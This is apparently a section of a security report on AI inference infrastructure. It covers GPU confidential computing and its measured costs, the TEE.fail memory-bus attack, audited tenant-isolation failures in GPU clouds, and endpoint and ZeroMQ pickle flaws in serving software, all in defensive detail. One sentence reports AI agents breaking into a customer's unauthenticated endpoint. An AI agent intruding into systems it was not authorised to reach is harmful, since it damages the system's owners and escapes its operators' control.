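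On its product page, NVIDIA promises protection "even within shared or multi-tenant infrastructure". A customer could take this to include several tenants on one GPU, especially since NVIDIA's first white paper on confidential computing described that arrangement, using MIG. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum noticed that the newer white paper had dropped it and asked whether it worked (*Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*). The only reply was a guess from someone who hadn't tried it. In another thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who couldn't turn on MIG in confidential mode was told in an undated reply that the combination "is not currently supported".

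NVIDIA's technical documentation is better evidence than either the product page or the forum, and it lists support only for whole GPUs. The August 2025 release notes allow several protected virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, and list Multi-Process Service as unsupported. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, also lists only whole GPUs, and it requires the operator to assign all of a host's GPUs to one virtual machine. In the configurations that NVIDIA documents as supported, tenants can therefore sometimes share a server but never a GPU.

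This rule removes the timing leaks between tenants on one GPU, but it leaves capacity idle when a model is small. It doesn't separate users of the same model server from each other.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) is the only benchmark here from a team that sells neither GPUs nor confidential cloud services. The team works for Anonym, a Mozilla company, and tested two models on a rented Google Cloud machine. In confidential mode, the first token took 22% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 28% longer from the larger one. The paper reports gaps in total throughput of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%.

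The other measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is by employees of Confidential.ai, which sells in this field. Phala has a similar business, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. All three also published results unfavorable to the technology, which makes their figures more believable.

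| Measured by | GPU | Model and its parameters | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, adapted software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
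| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, adapted software | About 3%, but 14% for short answers |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, standard software | 13–26% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, adapted software | 1–7.5% |

The differences depend more on software and the amount of arithmetic per token than on model size. The 30-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter model. That may be why it lost more speed, since the fixed overhead of confidential mode makes up a larger part of a shorter calculation.

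NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to its best result. In its own test with 128 simultaneous requests of moderate length, performance was 92.5% of normal.

Arithmetic runs at almost full speed because the GPU works on unencrypted data inside its own firewalled memory. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Transfers between the processor and the GPU ran at about a fifth of normal speed because the processor has to encrypt the data, place it in a bounce buffer and wait for the GPU to fetch it. Every transfer, however small, also takes time to set up. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time does this encryption for each GPU, so adding threads didn't help.

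They also measured the speed for transfers of different sizes on a B200. The last column applies their speeds to a 140-gigabyte model.

| Size of each transfer | Speed, gigabytes per second | Time for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kilobytes | 0.13 | 18 minutes |
| 64 kilobytes | 1.86 | 75 seconds |
| 1 megabyte | 7.21 | 19 seconds |
| 64 megabytes | 9.64 | 15 seconds |
| Large transfers with confidential mode off | 51.6 | 3 seconds |

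A server loads a model only occasionally, so users rarely notice this delay. The smaller messages sent for every token matter more. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds each time the processor sent the GPU a command. For a model server that sends 185 commands per token step, this adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5 milliseconds. In a test program with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them together reduced this to 1.04 times.

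Yin and Wang instead attribute nearly all the extra time in their tests to small copies of data, which took 44 times as long as usual, and very little to the commands. The two teams used different serving software and GPUs, so both may be right about their own systems. Both teams agree that serving programs lose the most when they try to copy data and calculate at the same time, because confidential mode forces them to wait for each copy. Changing one scheduling option in vLLM cut Yin and Wang's loss from 21.5% to 9%. They also reduced the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by using several protected channels at once. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs on hardware they no longer have, so small differences between the figures mean little.

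Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed the links that carry it by 11–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Training, which relies heavily on these links, ran 10–13% slower on eight GPUs.

Confidential mode also makes some routine work harder. It disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because an attacker could use them as a side channel. Session keys become weaker as they encrypt more data, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's software couldn't yet replace them during a session on Blackwell or in Protected PCIe mode. With Protected PCIe, NVIDIA told customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

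### What outside researchers could verify

A customer who relies on these protections has to trust NVIDIA's design instead of the operator. NVIDIA publishes the source code for part of its driver, but not for the GPU's firmware or CUDA's main libraries. Gu and colleagues therefore had to infer how the system works. They added logging to the open parts of the driver, replaced a library that the closed parts use so that they could see the calls to it, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They used an H100 in a server with AMD processors and looked for anything the operator could read or change as data moved between the virtual machine and the GPU.

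| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the queue information around them is readable. An operator could follow the activity, and might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | The contents are encrypted. The time taken gives some indication of the size |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted. A counter shows when an error occurs, which the researchers consider a low risk |
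| Shared memory management | Most of the traffic is encrypted. The channel that sets it up leaves its queue readable, though signatures should stop altered commands |
| Wiping freed memory | The commands are signed but readable. An operator could fake the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The researchers reported all this to NVIDIA. None of their experiments recovered a prompt or a model's weights, so the leaks mainly give clues about what the GPU is doing. However, weights and prompts travel by the last path, which the researchers couldn't inspect, though they did see CUDA fetch the keys it would need to encrypt that data. Asad and Grunseid provide some further evidence of encryption from a B200. While they copied 8.25 gigabytes out of the GPU, the decryption software processed 8.44 gigabytes, about what one would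 expect if it handled everything.

Attestation can prove that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA signed, but not that the firmware does what NVIDIA promises. Even basic facts are hard for outsiders to confirm. NVIDIA named one internal processor as responsible for GPU attestation in a talk, and a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the protected area. They also point out that NVIDIA added the protection to a large body of older software and has to update each path separately.

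### TEE.fail and the problem of physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device between a server's processor and one of its DDR5 memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The parts cost less than $1,000. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover secret keys, including one that an Intel processor uses to sign attestation reports.

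Someone with that key can forge a report and convince a customer that an ordinary machine is a protected one. This defeats the GPU's protection without breaking into the GPU, because the virtual machine holds the session keys and controls the GPU.

The attacker needs to open the server and control its system software. A remote intruder or another tenant can't normally open the server. Intel and AMD replied that they didn't design the protection to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix.

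Their position is consistent with their published limits, but it excludes much of what customers want. Customers hope not to have to trust the operator, who owns the building and has the best physical access. NVIDIA is less clear about the limit, and its description of the H100 lists physical attacks among the threats that confidential mode helps to counter. According to Gu and colleagues, the design accounts for an attacker who taps the connection between the processor and the GPU, but not for one who opens up a chip.

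Confidential computing protects much better against a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator than against an operator determined to cheat. A model owner can reduce the remaining risk by having its key server accept only specific processors known to be in a guarded building. The owner must then trust whoever guards the building, but that requires less trust than relying on everyone with an administrator's password.

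### Who uses confidential inference

Apple announced the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. Apple built it on servers with its own chips, so it didn't originally depend on NVIDIA's design. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple records measurements of that software in a public log and lets researchers inspect the software. The servers have no general administrator login and keep nothing from a request after answering it. Apple also photographs the components in detail before sealing each server, which addresses physical tampering like that in TEE.fail more directly than attestation does.

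Apple both designs and operates the service, so the purpose is to let users rely on more than Apple's word. NVIDIA now announces on its product page that its GPUs will support part of the service. Apple's outside inspectors may then face the closed firmware that limited Gu and colleagues.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a design for confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs. Prompts stay encrypted until they reach a small, trusted program, which must prove its identity before it receives the keys and then passes the prompts to the accelerator. The same method can protect the weights. A small program is easier to review than an entire model server, but the design works only if the larger programs around the trusted one never handle unencrypted data.

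Other companies use confidential computing to run a model on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA's product page describes a project by Dell and SpaceXAI that does this, and NVIDIA has published a general design for such deployments. The customer's data stays in its own data centre, and the model's maker keeps the weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation. Here the model's maker is the party that doesn't trust the operator. It has to send the weights, its most valuable files, to many sites it doesn't control, where customers can open the servers and examine them for as long as they like.

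## Separating customers across a GPU cluster

Most customers rent GPUs without confidential computing and rely on the provider to keep other customers out. A customer who rents entire servers avoids the risks of sharing a GPU or a hypervisor. But the cluster's networks, storage and management systems still serve many customers, and one fault in these systems can expose all those customers.

### What customers share when each has its own GPUs

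A GPU cluster has two main networks. The frontend network is usually Ethernet and connects the servers to storage and the internet. The backend network connects GPUs in different servers so they can work on the same model. It often uses InfiniBand, a fast type of network with its own security settings.

| Shared part | What it does | What another customer might get if separation fails |
|---|---|---|
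| Kubernetes control plane | Decides what runs on which machine | The names of other customers' jobs, or a way to run code in them |
| Frontend network | Connects servers to storage and the internet | A connection to other customers' servers |
| Backend network | Carries data between GPUs in different servers | A list of other customers' machines, or a route to them |
| Storage | Holds training data and weights | Other customers' files |
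| Monitoring | Collects measurements and logs | Records of what other customers run, and when |
| Management controllers | Start, stop and repair servers remotely | Control of a server from beneath its operating system |
| DPUs | Filter each server's traffic | The ability to remove the filters |

Providers usually separate customers on Ethernet by giving each one a virtual network. A DPU or switch labels every packet with the number of the sender's virtual network and delivers it only within that network. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes a version in which the DPU also blocks customers from the provider's management networks. Where NVLink joins GPUs in several servers, NVIDIA's software reserves each group of linked GPUs for one customer.

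### How SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters

The broadest public evidence on failures of this kind comes from an audit of 32 clusters from 25 providers, which Nanos and colleagues carried out for SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. They looked only for known weaknesses. In most cases they compared the installed software with the earliest version that fixed a published flaw, or checked whether the provider had configured a feature correctly. Some of the weaknesses had been public for more than three years.

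When the researchers found a way to run code in another customer's environment, they asked the provider for a second account and attacked that instead of a real customer's. Other faults did show them information about real customers, which some clusters displayed to anyone who looked. The researchers reported every fault to the provider and set a 90-day deadline, which no provider missed. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, they told its customers and investors.

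The article doesn't name the providers with the worst faults or give the number of clusters with each fault, so readers can't calculate failure rates. The sample may also be unusual because providers knew their clusters would be rated and had a reason to prepare them carefully, though one blamed a fault on its rush to deliver the machines. Many of the checks compared version numbers, and an outdated version doesn't prove that an attack would work.

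SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it published new ratings about three weeks after the security article. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to 19. Security is one of ten criteria, according to SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) stated that the firm's income from clients was unconnected to its ratings. The security article's specific findings are more reliable than its general tone, since some of the companies involved have confirmed parts of them.

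### A shared cluster that led to other customers' machines

One provider used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. Each customer gets its own API server, the part of the control plane that receives requests. The operator can run all customers' pods on the machines of one underlying cluster, an option called Shared Nodes, or give each customer its own machines, called Private Nodes.

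The provider had chosen Shared Nodes. Nanos and colleagues could see from their own account the names of other customers' namespaces and details of the hardware. This suggested that customers shared machines, so the researchers looked further and found three more faults.

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the GPU Operator that served every customer.
- The network policies that should have blocked connections between customers' pods did not work.
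- The kubelet, the program that starts containers on each node, was reachable from the internet on every node.

These faults gave them three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials or run code in its environment. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it to run code in their second account. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

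vCluster, the company behind the software, replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), arguing that the provider ignored its documentation, which tells operators to use Private Nodes for customers who need strong isolation. A separate control plane prevents one customer from seeing or changing another's Kubernetes settings, but it doesn't help if two customers' containers run on the same node and one of them breaks out.

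| Arrangement | Control plane | Machines | What a customer who escapes a container can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces in one cluster | Shared | Shared | Other customers on that machine, and possibly the whole cluster |
| vCluster with Shared Nodes | One per customer, on top of a shared cluster | Shared | The same |
| vCluster with Private Nodes | One per customer | One set per customer | Only that customer's machines, if the network is also separate |

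vCluster helped the provider redesign its system before SemiAnalysis published, so it probably had direct knowledge of the case, and it accepts the findings. The two accounts differ on one detail. Nanos and colleagues describe a shared control plane, while vCluster points out that its software gives each customer a control plane of its own. Both descriptions fit a system in which separate API servers all pass their work to one underlying cluster.

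The documentation supports vCluster's defence, but the company's marketing makes the mistake easier to make. One vCluster page quotes a SemiAnalysis security criterion, "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only", and concludes that any AI cloud running vCluster "meets the criterion by name". A provider could satisfy that wording with Shared Nodes, where only a container separates two customers on a machine. SemiAnalysis now asks for Private Nodes specifically, according to the criteria quoted in vCluster's reply.

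CoreWeave's older service, CoreWeave Classic, gave each customer a namespace on a shared cluster, and some customers ran vCluster inside theirs. By the time SemiAnalysis criticised this design in March 2025, CoreWeave had built a replacement in which customers don't share machines. vCluster says this took years and a large team. It has offered Private Nodes since August 2025 and claims that a provider can now build a similar service in days.

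### A dashboard with a key to every customer's data

Another provider gave customers a monitoring dashboard built with Grafana, a charting program. Grafana got its data from Prometheus, a database of measurements from all the provider's machines. When Nanos and colleagues opened their dashboard, they saw their own four servers and one that belonged to someone else. The provider corrected the display.

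They then found that the dashboard sent Prometheus a key that could read every customer's records, and that only the dashboard's settings limited what it displayed. By using the key directly, they could read measurements and logs for all the provider's customers, including banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

The records included the names of projects and pods, how full each directory was, how busy the GPUs were and how many requests each vLLM server had received. Some described the customers of companies that resell the provider's GPUs. Nanos and colleagues don't report finding prompts or weights. Still, a competitor could have used the records to tell when a laboratory started a large training job, and an attacker could have used them to choose a target.

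The provider fixed the fault within a week. Preventing it requires Prometheus, or a proxy in front of it, to check which customer is making the request and return only that customer's records. Each customer then needs a separate key, so that a mistake with one key exposes only one customer.

### How InfiniBand keys separate customers

An InfiniBand network has a subnet manager, a central program that gives every device an address and decides which devices may communicate. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes the keys that enforce these decisions.

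- The partition key (P_Key) works like a group number. Every ordinary packet carries one, and the switches and network cards discard the packet if it doesn't match a key on the receiver's list.
- The management key (M_Key) protects a device's settings. The device rejects changes from anyone who doesn't have its key.
- The SA_Key protects the records of the subnet administrator, a program that runs beside the subnet manager and answers questions about what is on the network.

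A partition key has 16 bits. The first bit is 1 if the device is a full member and 0 if it is a limited member, and the other 15 are the partition's number. Two devices can communicate if their partition numbers match and at least one is a full member. Engineers write the keys in base 16, with "0x" in front. The table uses keys from the clusters that Nanos and colleagues tested.

| One device's key | The other device's key | Can they communicate? |
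|---|---|---|
| 0xFFFF, full member of the default partition | 0x7FFF, limited member of the default partition | Yes |
| 0x7FFF, limited member | 0x7FFF, limited member | No |
| 0xFFFF, full member | 0xFFFF, full member | Yes |
| 0xA601, full member of partition 0x2601 | 0xF001, full member of partition 0x7001 | No |

Every InfiniBand network has a default partition, through which the subnet manager can reach all the devices. In a safe configuration, the subnet manager is a full member and the customers' servers are limited members, so each server can communicate with the manager but not with other customers' servers. If the servers are full members too, they can all contact each other. According to an NVIDIA manual, the company's subnet manager used to make every device a full member.

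These keys control access but don't encrypt anything. In an announcement, NVIDIA describes customers sharing a network as "cryptographically and logically separated", but its security guide states that the keys play no part in cryptographic operations.

### Two clusters with the wrong keys

On one cluster, the provider had created a partition for the testers with the key 0xA601 but had left the default partition, 0xFFFF, active and had not set the SA_Key correctly. When the testers queried the subnet administrator for what was on the network, they got 532 host names and endpoints, some of which revealed the names of other customers. They stopped there and advised the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

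Even if one customer can see another's machine, the network card checks a separate memory key before it lets a remote machine read or write memory. But a list of machines and their owners helps an attacker get started, and shared membership of the default partition removes a barrier between customers' machines.

This finding probably dates from November 2025, before the main audit. Nanos and colleagues write that the provider's marketing team twice asked them to delete or soften a finding they had published about visible endpoints. The team said engineers had corrected the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the test date.

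On another cluster, the testers' four servers were full members of both their own partition, 0x7001, and the default partition. The provider had set no M_Key. The servers could not contact one another with InfiniBand's standard test message, but the testers could find 80 machines on the network. The provider replied that it had rushed the handover and had not finished its usual preparation.

The missing M_Key probably explains why they could see the 80 machines. Discovery tools mostly use subnet management packets, which the subnet manager also uses to configure devices. NVIDIA's guide states that partition checks don't apply to these packets, because the manager has to reach devices before it has assigned them to partitions. Correct partitions alone would not have hidden the machines. An M_Key would have hidden them, but only at a high enough protection level. At level 0, a device returns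 its key to anyone who requests its port settings. At level 2, which NVIDIA recommends, it doesn't respond to management requests that lack the key.

The failed messages between the testers' own servers are harder to explain, because those servers shared two partitions. Nanos and colleagues blame the partition settings. A provider might notice such a fault quickly because the customer's training job won't run, whereas excessive visibility causes no errors and may go unnoticed for months.

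NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend keeping the default partition rather than deleting it, so that customers' servers can still reach the manager, but making those servers limited members. They also recommend setting the management keys to random values and replacing them every 24 hours. Another setting stops a server from sending subnet management packets. A customer with root access could undo it, so on bare metal the provider also has to lock the network card's configuration.

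NVIDIA concedes in its announcement that providers underuse these features, which it attributes to InfiniBand being less familiar than Ethernet. It now offers preset security profiles that it says cut the work from hours or days to minutes. The "Bare Metal Cloud" profile sets up partitions, but only "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" turns on all the management keys. A provider that chose the simpler profile could still have the second cluster's problem.

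Software can also keep checking the settings after installation. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes a monitor in NICo, NVIDIA's software for running GPU clouds. By default, it compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds and removes any servers that don't belong in them. It also raises an alert if a customer's server is a full member of the default partition, which would have caught the fault in both clusters.

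### The computer inside the network card

On bare metal, a DPU such as NVIDIA's BlueField often filters the customer's traffic in place of a hypervisor. The DPU is in effect a second computer inside the server. The customer controls the server, but the provider controls the DPU and, through it, what the server can reach.

This arrangement depends on the mode of the DPU that filters traffic. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes two. In the default, host-trusted mode, the server's administrator may manage the DPU. In zero-trust mode, only the data centre's staff may do so.

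| What the server's administrator can do | Host-trusted (default) | Zero-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the DPU's processor through RShim, a private link inside the server | Yes | No |
| Install new firmware on the DPU | Yes | Restricted |
| Take ownership of its network port | Yes | No |
| Read its hardware counters | Yes | No |

Host-trusted mode makes sense in a company's own data centre, where the same staff run the server and the network. In a bare-metal cloud, the customer has root access to the server, so keeping this default means trusting the person the provider wants to confine. A customer who took over the DPU could remove its filters, and might be able to send traffic labelled as another customer's if nothing else in the network checked the labels.

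Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim from inside customer accounts at a few providers and found it on at least one server. This shows an open route to the DPU, but they don't report using it to take one over. They also mention CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a BlueField management interface that could let a highly privileged user run code. They suspect an attacker could exploit the flaw through RShim, but NVIDIA doesn't identify RShim as the affected part in its notice.

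Zero-trust mode is easiest to turn on before the first customer arrives, because staff can't do it from the server itself and the change requires restarting the hardware. Staff also have to check the result, because NVIDIA lets operators turn on each restriction separately. A DPU could be in zero-trust mode with RShim still available.

### Firmware that outlasts a reinstalled server

Every server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that works even when the server is switched off. According to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup*, the provider's software uses the BMC to turn the server on and off, change its boot source, update firmware and open a remote console. Anyone who controls the BMC can therefore control the server, regardless of what its operating system does.

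Some providers in the audit had left the network of BMCs open to customers. According to *CoreWeave*, an earlier SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, CoreWeave instead disables the connections between a server's operating system and its BMC, and prevents BMCs from contacting one another. Very large customers who need BMC access get it through a guarded machine that can reach only their own servers.

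The BMC and the DPU store their firmware outside the server's main drives, so erasing the drives and reinstalling the operating system leaves that firmware unchanged. If one customer alters the firmware, the next customer may receive a server with a back door.

Researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware security vendor, demonstrated this in 2019 and called the attack Cloudborne. They rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and added an extra BMC account. They then returned the server and rented it again, recognising it by its serial number. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware.

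IBM rated the problem as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed. IBM nevertheless began to reinstall the BMC firmware before each new customer, even if the BMC reported the current version. This matters because altered firmware can report any version its author chooses. Nanos and colleagues describe an attack on a DPU that follows the same pattern, but a DPU gives an intruder a much more capable computer to hide in.

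NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how NICo prepares a server for its next customer.

1. It restarts the server into a small cleaning system and moves it from the customer's network to the provider's.
2. If the provider has turned on attestation, it checks measurements of the firmware and startup software.
3. It erases the drives, checks that the server is set to overwrite its memory on restart, and removes the server from the customer's InfiniBand partitions.
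4. It restarts the server to apply any waiting firmware settings.
5. It checks the hardware and firmware versions against its records, then marks the server as ready.

If a drive fails to erase, NICo keeps the server out of use. Reinstalling all the firmware is a manual procedure, which NVIDIA lists for providers whose own policy requires it. The measurements in the second step can reveal altered firmware, but providers can turn attestation off or run it in a permissive mode that doesn't block the server. Given Cloudborne, checking version numbers is weak protection, so Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the DPU's system and firmware between customers.

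Staff can also bypass the whole sequence. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* describes a command for servers stuck in an error state. The command skips the cleaning and may leave the previous customer's operating system running. NVIDIA warns that whoever uses it has to check for this, so keeping the two customers separate depends on one engineer's check.

### How long known flaws stay open

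NVIDIA published a fix in July 2025 for CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit flaw that lets a container image run code as root on the host. Nanos and colleagues tested for it nine to twelve months later with a harmless image that leaves a marker if the attack works. The attack worked at several providers and gave the researchers root access to the host.

That machine was itself a virtual machine, and they didn't try to escape from it. The virtual machine therefore limited what an attacker would have gained from the old toolkit. The article also lists escapes from virtual machines among its results, but it describes only the container escapes in detail, so its evidence against virtual machines is much weaker.

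One unnamed provider with a Bronze rating failed all four version checks that Nanos and colleagues show, which covered CUDA, Docker, the container runtime runc and its network card firmware. Its version of Docker had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Microsoft's Azure passed the same four checks, despite the outdated GPU driver the testers found in its clusters.

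Only a handful of the neoclouds automatically monitored security notices. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Nanos and colleagues consider this too slow now that AI models can write an attack from a published description of a flaw. Their own experience only partly supports that argument, because leading closed models refused much of the work. They therefore wrote most of their demonstrations by hand or with open models, one of which sometimes produced attacks that didn't work.

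Providers that join NVIDIA's embargo programme learn about flaws before the public does. SemiAnalysis reports that the cloud provider Vultr joined after its testers recommended it.

Installing a fix costs money even if the provider learns about it sooner. Suppose a provider has to stop 1,000 GPUs for two hours to replace a driver. At $2.65 per GPU-hour, it loses about $5,300 in rent. The customer may lose more, because a training job has to restart from its last saved copy. CoreWeave's system reduces the disruption by updating a server only after its jobs have finished.

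Firmware updates take even longer. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0 / Day 1 / Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo updates BMC and startup firmware only on servers that no customer is using. This avoids interruptions, but a customer may keep a server for a year or more. When providers have almost no spare GPUs, a server may rarely be empty long enough for routine maintenance.

### What stronger separation costs

Giving each customer its own machines costs almost nothing when customers rent whole servers anyway, as nearly all of CoreWeave's do, but it costs much more for small customers. If a customer needs two GPUs and the provider reserves a server with eight, the other six sit idle, which wastes about $380 a day at the same price. A provider can instead give each small customer a virtual machine with its own GPUs and accept the risk of a flaw in the hypervisor.

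Cleaning a server between customers is cheap by comparison. A provider loses about $21 in rent for each hour that an eight-GPU server spends between customers. This is trivial for a year's rental, but a provider that rents servers by the hour may have to clean each one several times a day. It costs more to build software that cleans servers reliably and to run a separate control plane for each customer, which staff have to monitor and upgrade.

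Tighter controls can also make a cluster less convenient to use. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report complaints that CoreWeave's restrictions block tools for measuring performance and the standard Linux system for running background services. Some customers resorted to awkward workarounds. For customers who need the highest security on a shared network, CoreWeave also turns off SHARP, a feature that lets InfiniBand switches do part of a job's arithmetic. This may slow some operations that combine results from many GPUs.

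CoreWeave charged about 10–15% more than competing neoclouds at the time of that review. The reviewers attribute the premium to the whole service, especially its reliability and support, so it doesn't show how much security costs.

Customers can check part of this before they sign a long contract. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a cluster's software with the earliest safe versions, and a customer with root access can see whether RShim is present. But a customer can't see which key the provider's dashboard uses, or whether the provider reinstalled the BMC's firmware after the last tenant left. To find out, the customer needs written answers from the provider or the right to have someone inspect the provider's systems.

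## Network controls for model endpoints

A provider can isolate a machine from other customers, but the customer using it usually decides which connections its model servers accept and make. The customer's network rules have to cover requests to the endpoint, traffic among the machines that run one model, and outbound traffic.

### A request to a public endpoint and to a private one

Suppose an insurer's claims application sends a question to a cloud-hosted model through a public endpoint. The application looks up the endpoint's name, gets an internet address and opens an encrypted connection to it. Anyone else on the internet can do the same, so the endpoint has to check that each request is authorized before answering it.

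For a private endpoint, the insurer uses AWS PrivateLink, Azure Private Link or Google's Private Service Connect. Each gives the model service an address inside the insurer's virtual network. The application still looks up the endpoint by name but gets this internal address, and the request travels over the cloud provider's network. The insurer's firewall rules determine which of its machines can connect. A private endpoint should still make the same checks as a public one.

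| Check | What it decides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Whether this machine or network may connect at all | Anyone on a permitted network |
| Identity | Which person or program the key or token belongs to | A thief with a working copy |
| Permission | Whether that identity may call this model | Any misuse that the role allows |
| Rate | Whether the identity has used too much in the past minute | Steady use below the limit |
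| Spend | Whether its costs have reached a cap | Theft of data, which costs little |

A rate limit should count tokens as well as requests. Sixty requests a minute total 6,000 prompt tokens if each prompt has 100 tokens, but six million if each has 100,000. A limit on requests alone treats both loads the same, although the second could occupy the GPUs and delay everyone else's answers.

On all three clouds, creating a private endpoint normally leaves the public one working until the customer blocks it, for example by turning off public access in Azure or by writing an AWS policy that denies requests arriving by any other route. If a team omits this step, its own application has a safer route, but an attacker with a stolen key can still use the public endpoint.

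### Why an endpoint needs both a login and a network rule

A company's internal network usually includes notebooks, build servers, laptops on the office VPN and any machine that an intruder has taken over. If a model server on that network has no authentication, all of them can use the model, and the server can't tell them apart, so it can't set separate limits or record who asked what. Some teams still leave out authentication because they give the server a private address and assume that only colleagues can reach it. Ray's developers relied on the same assumption about the network.

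OpenAI's agents broke into a Modal customer's software in July (Willison, 2026). Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had published an endpoint without authentication, which let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

Authentication also has to cover every path on the port. vLLM's built-in key option has covered only paths that begin with /v1 and left the others open, so a careful operator puts the server behind a proxy that exposes only the paths users need.

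A public endpoint with a login still accepts a stolen key that is valid, because the identity check tests only the key. Unit 42 advises tying each key to the company's own network so that a stolen key doesn't work from elsewhere. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes such a rule for sensitive resources, which rejects requests from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid. The rule doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from a machine inside an approved network. It is also awkward for staff who travel and for programs without a fixed network address.

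Login checks can have flaws. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated in 2026, the attackers probably combined a flaw that let a logged-in user run commands with a flaw in Starlette, a web library, that could weaken the login check. At Kestra, they probably used a flaw that bypassed the login. Attackers could still have taken over these servers if the owners had required a password, but a private address would have kept strangers from reaching the flaws.

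### Unauthenticated traffic inside a model server

A large model may need more GPUs than one machine has. The serving software then runs a worker process for each GPU and a coordinator that sends the workers instructions on which requests to handle next. Workers on other machines receive these instructions over the network.

Developers often left this traffic without authentication because they thought of the processes as one program on a private network. Authentication also delays the small, frequent messages and requires someone to distribute keys. ZeroMQ, a popular library for sending messages between programs, made the unsafe option easy by providing a Python function that receives a message and converts it to an object with pickle, the format that can contain executable code. Anyone who could connect to a socket (a program's network connection point) that used this function could run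 code on a GPU server.

Researchers at Oligo Security noticed this vulnerability in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Their report *ShadowMQ* describes how they then found nearly identical code in other projects, some of it copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used serving program, began with a note saying it was adapted from vLLM.

| Project | Reported | Response, according to Oligo |
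|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that contains only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a code to each message that proves the sender has a shared key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Not stated | Incomplete fixes |
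| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Not stated | No fix |

Changing the message format is a stronger fix than NVIDIA's method, which rejects messages from senders without the shared key but still lets an intruder who obtains the key send code. In vLLM, the flaw was on the secondary machines, which connect to a main one, so an attacker usually had to control the main machine first or redirect its traffic. The attacker could then use the flaw to compromise the rest of the group.

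The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. The raters may have disagreed about how likely it was that a stranger could reach the socket. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and judged that some clearly belonged to production model servers. But much software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't measure how many model servers were vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but described no real victims.

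Operators can reduce the risk without waiting for a fix by encrypting and authenticating the traffic and by making the socket listen only on the internal network interface. The common setting "tcp://*" makes it listen on all interfaces.

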